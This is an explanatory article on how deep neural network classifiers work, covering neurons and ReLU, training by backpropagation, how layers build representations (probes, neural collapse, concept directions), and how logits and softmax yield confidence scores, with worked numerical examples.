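# How deep neural networks classify, what their confidence scores mean, and why their workings are hard to interpret

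## What is a deep neural network classifier?

Classification is the task of assigning an input to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. Examples include identifying the animal in a photograph and labeling an email "spam" or "not spam". A deep neural network classifier is a program that does this with a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers that encode the input, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs one number per class. The class with the highest number is the prediction. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also deep neural network classifiers. Their classes are the entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, and they produce text by repeatedly classifying which entry comes next.

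Handwritten digits are the usual teaching example. A 28-by-28-pixel image is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and there are ten classes, the digits 0 to 9. People recognise a 3 at a glance, but writing rules that identify every 3 from its pixel values is very hard, as the 3Blue1Brown lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* points out. With a neural network, engineers choose a general formula with thousands of adjustable numbers instead of writing rules about digits. An automatic procedure then adjusts those numbers until the formula classifies most example images correctly.

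### Neurons and layers

The building block is the artificial neuron, also known as a unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the bias. A simple nonlinear function then turns the total into the neuron's output, its activation. The function in this account is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

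activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Suppose a neuron's inputs are three pixels in a vertical line, with weights 2, 2 and −3 from top to bottom and a bias of −1. If the upper two pixels are bright (0.9 and 0.8) and the lowest is dark (0.1), the total is 1.8 + 1.6 − 0.3 − 1 = 2.1, and the activation is also 2.1. If the lowest pixel brightens to 0.9, the total drops to −0.3 and ReLU turns it into 0. So this neuron responds to the lower edge of a bright area but stays at zero inside a uniformly bright one. The weights determine which pattern the neuron responds to, and the bias determines how strong the pattern has to be before the activation rises above zero.

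A layer is a set of such neurons working side by side on the same inputs. If each neuron's weights form one row of a matrix W, and the biases form a list b, a single expression covers the whole layer:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, h is the list of activations, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. The next layer takes h as its input, so a network is a composition of functions, one per layer. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* (artint.info) writes this as f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))). The number of functions, n, is the network's depth, and "deep" refers only to this. The last function is the output layer, which usually leaves out the ReLU. A further formula, the softmax, converts its raw scores (the logits) into probabilities. All the layers before the output layer are hidden layers, and their activations are the network's internal representations of the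 input.

### Why the nonlinearity is needed

ReLU looks like a minor detail, but without it depth would add nothing. Two layers without ReLU compute

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

W₂W₁ is a single matrix and W₂b₁ + b₂ is a single list of biases, so one layer could do the same computation as these two. The same reasoning extends to any number of layers.

A single layer of weighted sums cannot compute some simple functions. Suppose an image has only two pixels, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when they match and 0 when they differ. For any formula of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the outputs for the matching images, (0,0) and (1,1), add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the outputs for (1,0) and (0,1). But the first pair should add up to 2 and the second to 0, so no choice of weights works. A network with two hidden neurons can compute this function. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁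 − x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is 1 minus their sum. When the pixels match, both neurons are at 0 and the output is 1. When they differ, exactly one neuron is at 1 and the output is 0. Without the ReLUs, the two hidden values would always add up to 0, so the output would be 1 for every image.

Training can find this kind of solution without a person setting the weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible inputs, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical row therefore cancelled to zero in both hidden units, while any other row switched on one of the units, which suppressed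 the output.

The 1986 network used a different nonlinearity, the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. It becomes almost flat for large positive or negative totals, and there a small change to a weight has hardly any effect on the output, which slows training down. ReLU is flat only for negative totals. According to the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons*, it has mostly replaced the sigmoid in hidden layers. (Many language models use smoothed relatives of ReLU. The argument about collapsing matrices applies to them in the same way.)

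### Counting the parameters

The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. 3Blue1Brown's digit network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units each, and 10 outputs. Every unit has one weight for each unit in the layer before it, so the count goes as follows:

| Connection | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 |
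| Second hidden layer to output | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 |
| Total | 12,960 | 42 |

That makes 13,002 parameters for a network that reads small, centred, black-and-white digits. The models behind today's most capable AI systems have billions, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). One billion parameters is about 77,000 times as many as the digit network has.

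### Convolution and the transformer

In the digit network, every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the layer before. Deep networks built entirely this way are rare in practice. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024), a review of the field, lists convolutional networks and transformers among the few designs that have dominated. Both also consist of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, but they arrange the connections differently.

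A convolutional network reuses the same weights across an image. In a plain network, an edge detector's weights are tied to particular pixels, so a detector for the top left corner can't find edges in the bottom right. But according to notes for Stanford's CS231n course, a vertical edge is as useful to detect in one place as in another. A convolutional layer therefore slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image, computing the same weighted sum at every position. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The digit classifier in the University of Washington's *neural networks* lesson starts with 32 filters of 3 by 3 weights, which have 320 parameters including biases. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and the same number of outputs would need about 17 million. Between its convolutional layers, the classifier also shrinks the maps by keeping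 only the largest value in each 2-by-2 window, so that later filters cover a larger part of the original image.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, has to deal with a different problem, that a word's meaning depends on other words, near or far. The text enters as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network holds a list of numbers for each one. An operation called attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's list into three new lists, called its query, key and value. In "she sat on the river bank", the layer compares the query of "bank" with the key of every token up to and including "bank". It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives one score per token. It then converts the scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, averages the values in those proportions, and adds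 the result to the list for "bank". If "river" has a high score, the list for "bank" now carries information that distinguishes a riverside from a financial institution. A small ordinary network then processes each token's list separately, and both operations repeat in the next layers. Each layer computes its attention proportions afresh for every text, whereas the weight between two units in the digit network is the same for every image.

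### How training sets the weights

Training begins with labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answer. A digit classifier learns from images labelled with the correct digit. A language model gets its labels from the text itself, since the right answer at each point is the token that came next. The weights start as small random numbers so that the units in a layer differ from one another. If the units all started the same, every adjustment would change them in the same way and they would stay identical.

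A loss function expresses how wrong the network's outputs are as a single number. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. Classifiers today mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is larger when the network gives the correct class a lower probability. Training means finding weights that make the loss small over the whole set of examples.

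Gradient descent does this in small steps. For each weight, the procedure works out the derivative of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly while everything else stayed the same. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (derivative of the loss with respect to the weight)

The training algorithm then recomputes the derivatives and takes another step, repeating this many thousands of times or more. For large networks, each step uses only a small batch of examples, because going through the full training set every time would be too slow.

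Backpropagation is the method for getting the derivatives. One could estimate them by nudging each weight in turn and running the network again, but with a billion weights that means a billion runs for a single step. Backpropagation needs one run forward and one backward. It rests on the chain rule of calculus, by which the derivatives along a chain of dependent quantities multiply. The forward run computes and stores all the activations. The backward run starts at the output, where the derivative of the loss follows directly from the loss formula, and then goes through the layers in reverse:

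1. For each unit, multiply the derivative with respect to its activation by the slope of the nonlinearity. For ReLU the slope is 1 if the total was positive and 0 if it was negative. This gives the derivative with respect to the unit's total.
2. For each weight into that unit, multiply the derivative of the total by the input that the weight multiplies.
3. For each unit in the layer below, add up the derivatives of the totals it feeds into, each times the connecting weight. This gives the derivative with respect to that unit's activation, and step 1 can begin again one layer down.

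In the earlier example of the edge-detecting neuron, suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's total is −0.5, so a higher total would reduce the loss. The first pixel was 0.9, so the derivative for the first weight is −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 2 to 2.045. A training step does this calculation for every weight in the network.

The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights, because it can stop at weights where any small change increases the loss, even though better ones exist further away. Rumelhart and colleagues rarely found this to be a serious problem, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Their networks were tiny, but later experience with training far larger ones by the same method supports their finding.

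A network with a low loss on its training examples may still classify new inputs badly, because a network with enough parameters can fit the peculiarities of the examples it trained on. Developers therefore hold back some of the data for testing. The University of Washington lesson trains its classifier on 80 per cent of a collection of 70,000 digit images and tests it on the other 20 per cent. Developers often hold back a further portion, the validation set, for decisions such as when to stop training. In 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, and it got the remaining four right, though four cases are a very small test. Even a large test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a good score on it is evidence about inputs of that kind. The digits in the lesson's collection, for instance, are all centred in their frames,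 unlike digits in a street photograph.

### A short history

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a network whose units fire when the sum of their excitatory and inhibitory inputs reaches a threshold. The network learns through changes in the strength of the units' outputs. In perceptrons, designers fixed the connections into the intermediate units, so those units could not learn to respond to new patterns. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart and colleagues published in *Nature* in 1986, removed that limit. They credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with independently discovering variants. The approach became dominant in image recognition after *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million parameters and learned from more than a million photographs to sort images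 into 1,000 classes. Its first choice was wrong on just under 40 per cent of the test photographs, a considerably lower error rate than that of any earlier system.

### What people choose and what training sets

People choose the network's architecture, meaning the kind, number and size of its layers, sometimes for simple practical reasons. 3Blue1Brown, for example, used 16 units per hidden layer partly because 16 fitted on the screen. People also choose the training data and its labels, the loss function, and settings such as the step size, but they do not choose the weights. OpenAI describes its own role similarly: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

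An engineer can therefore explain why the digit network has 13,002 parameters but cannot look up what any one of them is for. Each has its value because a long series of small adjustments together lowered the loss, and the training procedure records no other reason. The labels specify only the desired output for each training image, so training also determines what the hidden units respond to.

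## How do layers turn raw input into abstract representations?

A layer turns one list of numbers into another. If each list gives the coordinates of a point, then a layer moves points. The output layer computes weighted sums, so the boundary between any two classes in its input space is flat (a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Photographs of cats and dogs, as lists of pixel values, have no flat boundary between them, so the hidden layers have to move the points until a flat boundary can separate them.

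### Exclusive-or

The smallest example is exclusive-or, the reverse of the two-pixel task in the previous section. The answer is 1 when two on-off pixels differ and 0 when they match. The four possible images are the corners of a square, with each class on opposite corners. No straight line separates the classes because, as the previous section showed, any weighted sum has the same total over both pairs of opposite corners. It therefore cannot be positive at both corners of one pair and negative at both corners of the other.

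Now add a hidden layer with two units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| Image (x₁, x₂) | Totals before ReLU | Activations (h₁, h₂) | h₁ − 2h₂ | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

In the new coordinates, the line h₁ − 2h₂ = 0.5 has one class on each side.

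The weighted sums alone did not separate the classes, because they put the images on a straight line with the two "differ" images between the two "match" images. ReLU then moved one point from (0, −1) to (0, 0), which bent the line enough for a flat boundary to separate the classes. In general, a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the original inputs, so any flat boundary that exists after a linear step existed before it. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear step doesn't reduce separability either, as long as it keeps distinct inputs distinct. The nonlinearity can increase or reduce separability, because it can move points to either side of a boundary.

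Because the layer maps the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same point, no later layer can recover which of the two pixels was on. This doesn't affect the result, since exclusive-or gives the same answer for both images. One ordinary meaning of "abstraction" is discarding differences that don't matter to the task. The end of this section gives a stricter one.

### Linear regions and what depth adds

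For any input, each ReLU unit is either on (it passes its total through) or off (it outputs zero). With the on-off pattern fixed, a layer computes h = D(Wx + b), where D is a diagonal matrix with a one for each unit that is on and a zero for each that is off. This is a linear map plus a constant, and stacking such layers gives another map of the same form. So a ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and applies a single linear formula in each. In the exclusive-or network, the output score is x₁ + x₂ when that sum is between 0 and 1, and 2 − x₁ − x₂ when it is greater than 1. The score rises and then falls along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), as if the square were folded along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.

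Folding explains why depth is worth having. Take a single input x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two units that computes

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

This function rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, so it folds the interval in half. A second copy of the layer, applied to g(x), folds it again, giving a graph with two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so ten copies, with 20 units in total, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same graph, because each unit contributes one kink and so adds at most one piece.

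*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) extended the folding argument to inputs with many dimensions and showed that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) used the same kind of repeated folding to prove that some deep networks of modest size compute functions that much shallower networks cannot approximate without exponentially many units.

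Both results concern weights that a mathematician can write down. They don't show whether gradient descent finds such weights, or whether telling cats from dogs requires a function with so many folds. Researchers need experiments to find out what layers do after training.

### Feature images and clusters

In an early and influential experiment, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) traced single activations in a network much like AlexNet back through the layers to the pixels. This produced an image of the pattern that had activated each unit. Units in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and color, those in the third to textures, and those in the fourth to parts typical of a class, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Some units in the fifth layer responded to whole objects in varying poses.

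This method provides much of the evidence for the familiar account that layers detect edges, then parts, then objects. Its weakness is that the pictures come from the images that activate a unit most strongly, and people supply the descriptions. A unit that looks like a dog-face detector on its top images may respond more weakly to quite different things, a problem discussed in a later section.

In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2022) studied whole layers rather than single units. He passed photographs through ResNet152, a convolutional network with over a hundred layers, and treated each layer's representations as a cloud of points. He then looked for peaks, where the points are densest, without using the labels. The early layers removed patterns irrelevant to the class, and by layer 34 the cloud had a single peak. At layer 97 there were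 two, one of animals and one of objects. Peaks for the final classes emerged only around layer 140. During training, the broad division also appeared before the fine-grained classes.

So abstraction increases with depth in this network, but very unevenly. This seems to conflict with *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2023), which measured how widely the representations of each class scatter around their own average, compared with how far apart the class averages are. In trained classifiers, each layer reduced this ratio by roughly the same factor. (If the factor were one half, eight layers would reduce the ratio to 1/256 of its starting value.) Both findings can be right, because the ratio can fall steadily while a photograph's nearest neighbors still belong to other classes. An equal reduction in the ratio therefore doesn't mean that every layer adds an equal share of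 meaning. Architecture also matters. Doimo found a more gradual process in a vision transformer, with peaks already present in the middle of the network.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a more direct way to ask whether a layer has made some property easy to read. The procedure is short:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run labelled inputs through it and record the activations of one layer.
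3. Train a linear classifier, with a score of the form w·h + b for each class, to predict the label from those activations alone.
4. Test the classifier on inputs it did not train on, and repeat for the other layers.

The probe is deliberately limited to drawing flat boundaries, so high accuracy means that the layer already represents the classes in a way that a flat boundary can separate. In *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached probes throughout image classifiers and found that the probes' accuracy rose with depth.

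A rising curve means that deeper layers put information about the image into a form that a linear probe can use more easily. They don't contain more of that information, because each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's and can only keep or lose what it receives. In the exclusive-or network, for example, a linear probe can recover the answer from the hidden layer but not from the input, even though the input completely determines the answer.

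A successful probe also doesn't prove that training shaped the layer. In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) consider two classes whose points lie on two different low-dimensional flat surfaces through the origin. They prove that a single layer with random weights, if wide enough, makes these classes linearly separable with high probability. The required width grows roughly with the cube of the surfaces' dimension and increases as the angle between them shrinks. The proof requires a squaring function in place of ReLU, but ReLU had similar width requirements in their experiments. They estimate that each class in a common set of small photographs has a dimension on the order of ten, which would require a width on the order of a thousand. Practical networks have layers of that size. A sensible experiment therefore compares the probe's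 accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on an untrained one.

The most important limit of probes is that they cannot show whether the network uses the information they detect. Suppose the exclusive-or network had a third hidden unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), to which the output layer gave a weight of zero. A probe on the hidden layer could report the first pixel's value perfectly, but the output would not depend on h₃. In a real network, a probe cannot distinguish such a by-product from information that affects the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that researchers tend to conflate: that a linear probe can read a property from a representation, and that the rest of the network uses that property to produce the output. To test the second claim, an experimenter has to intervene by changing the activations to encode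 a different value of the property, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output changes to match. In the exclusive-or network, changing h₃ from 0 to 1 leaves the answer the same, whereas changing h₂ from 0 to 1 for the image (1, 0) flips it.

### Where classes separate in language models

In a language model, the output layer stores one list of weights for each vocabulary entry. The model computes an entry's logit by multiplying each weight by the corresponding number in the final representation and adding up the results. For the model to answer "positive" or "negative" correctly about film reviews, the difference between its final representations of positive and negative reviews has to point along the difference between the output weights for those two words. Separating the reviews in some other direction isn't enough.

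*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning* (2025) analyzes these two requirements, which it calls separability and alignment. It studies in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new case. Early layers mostly increased separability. Later layers removed content irrelevant to the label and aligned the rest with the output weights. The solved examples improved accuracy mainly by improving alignment, so the model's representations had often separated the cases without them.

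Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) report a replication in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, using Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and tasks that included labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They also applied the output weights to the intermediate layers, as if each were the last, to see which words would have scored highest there. The scores remained spread over much of the vocabulary when the model was given no solved examples, but narrowed abruptly to the permitted labels in the later layers when it was given some.

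*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B represent emotions. Separability between emotions rose with depth and tapered off in the final layers. When a model assigned the wrong emotion to a text, the representation drifted from layer to layer away from the true emotion and towards the one the model would output. This is consistent with earlier layers describing the input and later layers preparing the answer.

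Probe accuracy in the final layers varies between models. In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026), probes for sentence categories in Llama-3.2-1B reached their best accuracy, 97.5 per cent, between layers 12 and 16 of 16. In Gemma-3-1B, a model of similar size, accuracy declined in the deeper layers and was close to chance in the last. A language model does not have to keep a property readable after using it, because the last layer only has to predict the next token. An image classifier differs because experimenters usually probe it for the property it has to output.

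### Neural collapse

Image classifiers can take separation to an extreme. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked the last hidden layer of three network designs on seven image collections and found the same geometry emerging in all of them. It has four parts:

1. The representations of all training images of a class converge on a single point, the class average.
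2. The class averages become equally long, measured from their common center, and the angle between any two of them becomes the same, as wide as possible.
3. The output layer's weights for each class come to point in the same direction as that class's average.
4. The network's decision reduces to choosing the class whose average is nearest.

If every pair of C classes is separated by the same angle, the largest possible angle has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). Three classes end up 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle seen from its center, and ten classes end up about 96 degrees apart.

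This happens because training continues after the network labels every training image correctly. The cross-entropy loss is still above zero at that point, and it keeps falling as the probability of the correct class gets closer to 1. In *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli (2022) reviews proofs that the symmetrical arrangement has the lowest loss when the size of the network's outputs is limited. Many of these proofs treat the last hidden layer's activations as numbers that training can set freely, regardless of the image. They therefore explain why the arrangement minimizes the loss, but not how the earlier layers produce it from images.

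Papyan and colleagues observed collapse when every class had the same number of training images and they used no data augmentation (altered copies of the images). They trained the networks for 300 or 350 passes through the data, long after the error on the training images had nearly vanished. Over the same period, the networks tended to become more accurate on new images and more resistant to deliberately misleading ones, which the researchers attributed in part to the geometry.

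Later work gives reasons for caution about that benefit. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse on the training images does not carry over to test images, and that longer training can make the last layer's representations less useful for other tasks. Doimo's results also suggest that collapse may be far from complete in practice. Under full collapse, all classes would be equally far apart, so a husky would be no closer to a wolf than to a teapot. But Doimo could still reconstruct the family relationships between classes from the arrangement of the peaks in ResNet152's output layer.

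Language models usually don't meet the conditions. The same opening words can have many correct continuations, so the error on the training text can't reach zero. The symmetrical arrangement also needs at least C − 1 dimensions, and vocabularies are usually many times larger than the width of the layers.

### Concepts as directions

Neural collapse is about the classes that the network has to output. Networks also represent properties that nobody asked them to label, and the leading idea about these is the linear representation hypothesis: a network represents a property of the input, a feature, as a direction in a layer's space. Adding a multiple of the direction to a representation should change that property and leave others alone. The standard illustration comes from early word representations, where the step from "king" to "queen" was close to the step from "man" to "woman". (A layer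 can hold more such directions than it has dimensions if they overlap slightly, which is known as superposition, and sparse autoencoders are a tool for finding them. Later sections cover both.)

The evidence for the hypothesis that features are directions varies. Lee and colleagues recount that one well-known set of word representations scored 75 per cent on analogy questions of the king-and-queen type, but less than 30 per cent on a larger and more varied test. Some features also have other shapes. Transformer language models place the days of the week and the months around a circle, which suits their cyclical order. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is therefore false. The weak version, that some are, is hard to refute because its defenders can reply that it never covered the feature in a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues propose that any claim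 should specify the model, layer, feature and data so that it can be tested.

Whether researchers find a representation in a network can depend on which feature they probe for. In one case, researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello and then probed its layers for the state of the board. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the researchers instead probed for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe reached 99 per cent in the fourth layer. The model had represented the pieces by whose turn it was rather than by colour.

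The proofs that training promotes directions apply to the last layer, where the softmax and the loss act on the representation directly, but experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers. In a study of features such as truthfulness and refusal, for instance, the directions were clearest at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open problem.

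### Measuring abstraction

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn the question of whether a concept has a consistent direction into a number. Suppose a network sees squares and circles, each either red or blue. Take the average representation of red squares and subtract that of red circles. The result, u_red, is the direction from circle to square among red things. Do the same for blue things to get u_blue. The abstraction score of "shape" is the cosine of the angle between the two:

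α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

A score of 1 means shape has the same direction whatever the color, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. A score of 0 means the two directions are perpendicular. If u_red = (2, 1) and u_blue = (2, −1), the score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

The score α can be used to estimate how often a probe trained to tell red squares from red circles will misclassify blue ones. If the probe's outputs for each blue shape follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, its error rate is approximately Φ(−α‖u_blue‖/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the blue squares and circles are four standard deviations apart, the error rate is about 2 per cent at α = 1, about 12 per cent at α = 0.6, and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, at α = 0.

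To study how training changes the score, Yang and colleagues begin with networks that have no nonlinearity at all. Such networks can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, as the previous section showed, but depth still affects which weights training settles on, and the equations have exact solutions. The key quantity is ν, the ratio of noise to signal. The signal is the part of the data that depends on shape alone, and the noise is the part that depends on the particular combination of shape and color. The score is then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). For a network with L hidden layers, their result for the last one at the end of training amounts to

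ν = ν_input^(1/(L+1)) × ν_target^(L/(L+1))

where ν_input and ν_target are the ratios for the raw inputs and for the outputs that the labels ask for. As L grows, the influence of the inputs fades and that of the targets takes over. If the inputs have a score of 0.2 and the targets 0.9, the last hidden layer ends at 0.68 with one hidden layer, 0.84 with four and 0.87 with nine. Within one network, the score also moves step by step from that of the inputs towards that of the last layer. Depth increases abstraction only when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. Ordinary class labels usually are. The targets of a language model are noisier, since the next token is one of several that could have followed. This could be part of the reason why its clearest directions are not in the last layers, though that is a conjecture.

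Adding the nonlinearity back can make the representation less abstract. For networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that ReLU (or an S-shaped alternative) never increases a positive abstraction score and generally lowers it. In the exclusive-or network, which is far smaller than the theorem assumes, the same ReLU that makes the classes separable also lowers the score. Here the concept is "the first pixel is on" and the context is the second pixel. Before ReLU, switching on the first pixel moves the representation by (1, 1) in both contexts, so the score is 1. After ReLU, the movement is (1, 0) when the second pixel is off and (1, 1) when it is on, so the score drops to 0.71.

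Without a nonlinearity, perfectly clean targets guarantee a final score of 1, however noisy the inputs are. With ReLU, and under some further simplifying assumptions, they guarantee this only if the input noise is no greater than the signal.

All these proofs assume exactly two yes-or-no concepts, symmetric data, and an output layer that is always optimal, and the proofs for deep networks cover only linear ones. Yang and colleagues therefore ran experiments where the assumptions fail. In small convolutional networks trained on images of colored shapes, the final score was higher in networks with more layers, and scores also rose from layer to layer within a network.

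To test whether the nonlinearity lowers the score in large models, they measured the score at a layer, then replaced the nonlinearity in the block just before it with a function that leaves its input unchanged, and measured again. In DINOv3, a vision transformer, the score for shape improved or stayed the same at every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, they tested 18 concepts, each a translation between two languages with 80 word pairs (such as "man" and "hombre"). The score rose for all 18. The accuracy of probes on unfamiliar examples improved or stayed the same for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

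The effect consistently goes the same way, but its practical size in the language model is small. These models use a smooth function similar to ReLU, which the proof does not cover. The original network also does not compute its answers from the altered activations, so a cleaner direction found in them still needs an intervention test on that network.

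## How does the network produce class probabilities?

By its last hidden layer, a trained classifier has transformed its inputs into representations in which flat boundaries can separate most of the classes. The network then computes the logits and converts them into probabilities with the softmax.

### Logits

If h is the representation in the last hidden layer, and class k has the weights wₖ and the bias bₖ, its logit is

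zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The dot product wₖ · h is the usual weighted sum. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits has only two units in its last hidden layer, and a photograph gives them the activations (2, 1).

| Class | Weights | Bias | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 |
| Dog | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Rabbit | (0, 2) | −1 | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 |

The dot product also equals the length of wₖ times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. A class therefore gets a high logit when the representation points in roughly the same direction as the class's weights, and increasing the length of either makes the logit larger still. Logits can be positive or negative and have no natural unit, so a logit of 4 is meaningful only relative to the other classes' logits.

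### Softmax

The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Here K is the number of classes. For the photograph above, this gives:

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Probability if all logits double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 | 0.980 |
| Dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| Rabbit | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
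| Total | | 64.71 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction is "cat", and its probability, 0.844, is the confidence score.

The name "softmax" comes from the speech researcher John Bridle. He explains in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1990) that the formula is a smooth version of picking the maximum and keeps the scores in the same order. It uses exponentials because logits can be negative and probabilities can't. Bridle also points out that if the logits were always positive, one could divide each by their sum, which would turn (4, 2, 1) into 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143.

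Doubling the logits leaves the ranking alone but raises the confidence from 0.844 to 0.980. So two networks can agree on the class of every photograph and still report very different confidence scores, and their accuracy gives no hint as to which scores are better. (Temperature scaling, a correction that the next section covers, divides all the logits by one number for this reason.)

The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logits are 4 for cat and 2 for dog, cat is e^(4 − 2) = 7.39 times as probable as dog, and each additional point of difference multiplies that ratio by 2.718. With only two classes, a confidence of 90 per cent requires a difference of about 2.2, 99 per cent requires 4.6, and 99.9 per cent requires 6.9.

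Adding the same number to every logit therefore doesn't change the probabilities. Subtracting 4 from each of (4, 2, 1) gives (0, −2, −3). The exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 1.185. Dividing by that total gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 again, because every exponential and the total have shrunk by the same factor, e⁴. Programmers subtract the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials, to avoid numbers too large for the computer.

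It also means that the probabilities carry no trace of the logits' overall level. A second photograph with logits of (−6, −8, −9) matches all three classes' weights far worse than the first, yet it gets exactly the same three probabilities. (The energy score, which a later section covers, is an attempt to make use of the level.)

### Why "none of these" is not an option

Softmax divides a total of 1 among the classes on the list. If someone gives the animal classifier a photograph of a teapot, the probabilities of cat, dog and rabbit still add up to 1, and the highest is at least one third. The list has no entry for anything else, so each number is at best the probability of that class given that the photograph shows one of the three animals.

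The alternative is to pass each logit separately through the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve from the first section:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the teapot's logits are −3, −4 and −5. Softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which looks like a fairly confident "cat". The sigmoids give 0.047, 0.018 and 0.007, which means "no" for each class. For the logits (4, 2, 1), the sigmoids give 0.982, 0.881 and 0.731. These add up to 2.59, but the probabilities should add up to 1 if the photograph shows exactly one animal. Bridle recommended softmax for choosing one class out of several because sigmoids suit separate yes-or-no events. Sigmoids are a natural choice for tagging photographs in which a cat and a dog can appear together.

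With sigmoid outputs, a network can give every class a low probability, meaning "none of these", but it won't always do so for an image outside those classes. If the training set has only cats, dogs and rabbits, the "cat" output's only negative examples are dogs and rabbits, and nothing in training determines how it responds to teapots. Adding an "other" class has a similar problem, because it needs training examples and no collection covers everything that isn't a cat, a dog or a rabbit.

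With exactly two classes, softmax gives the same probabilities as a sigmoid applied to the difference between the two class scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z₁) gives p₁ = σ(z₁ − z₂).

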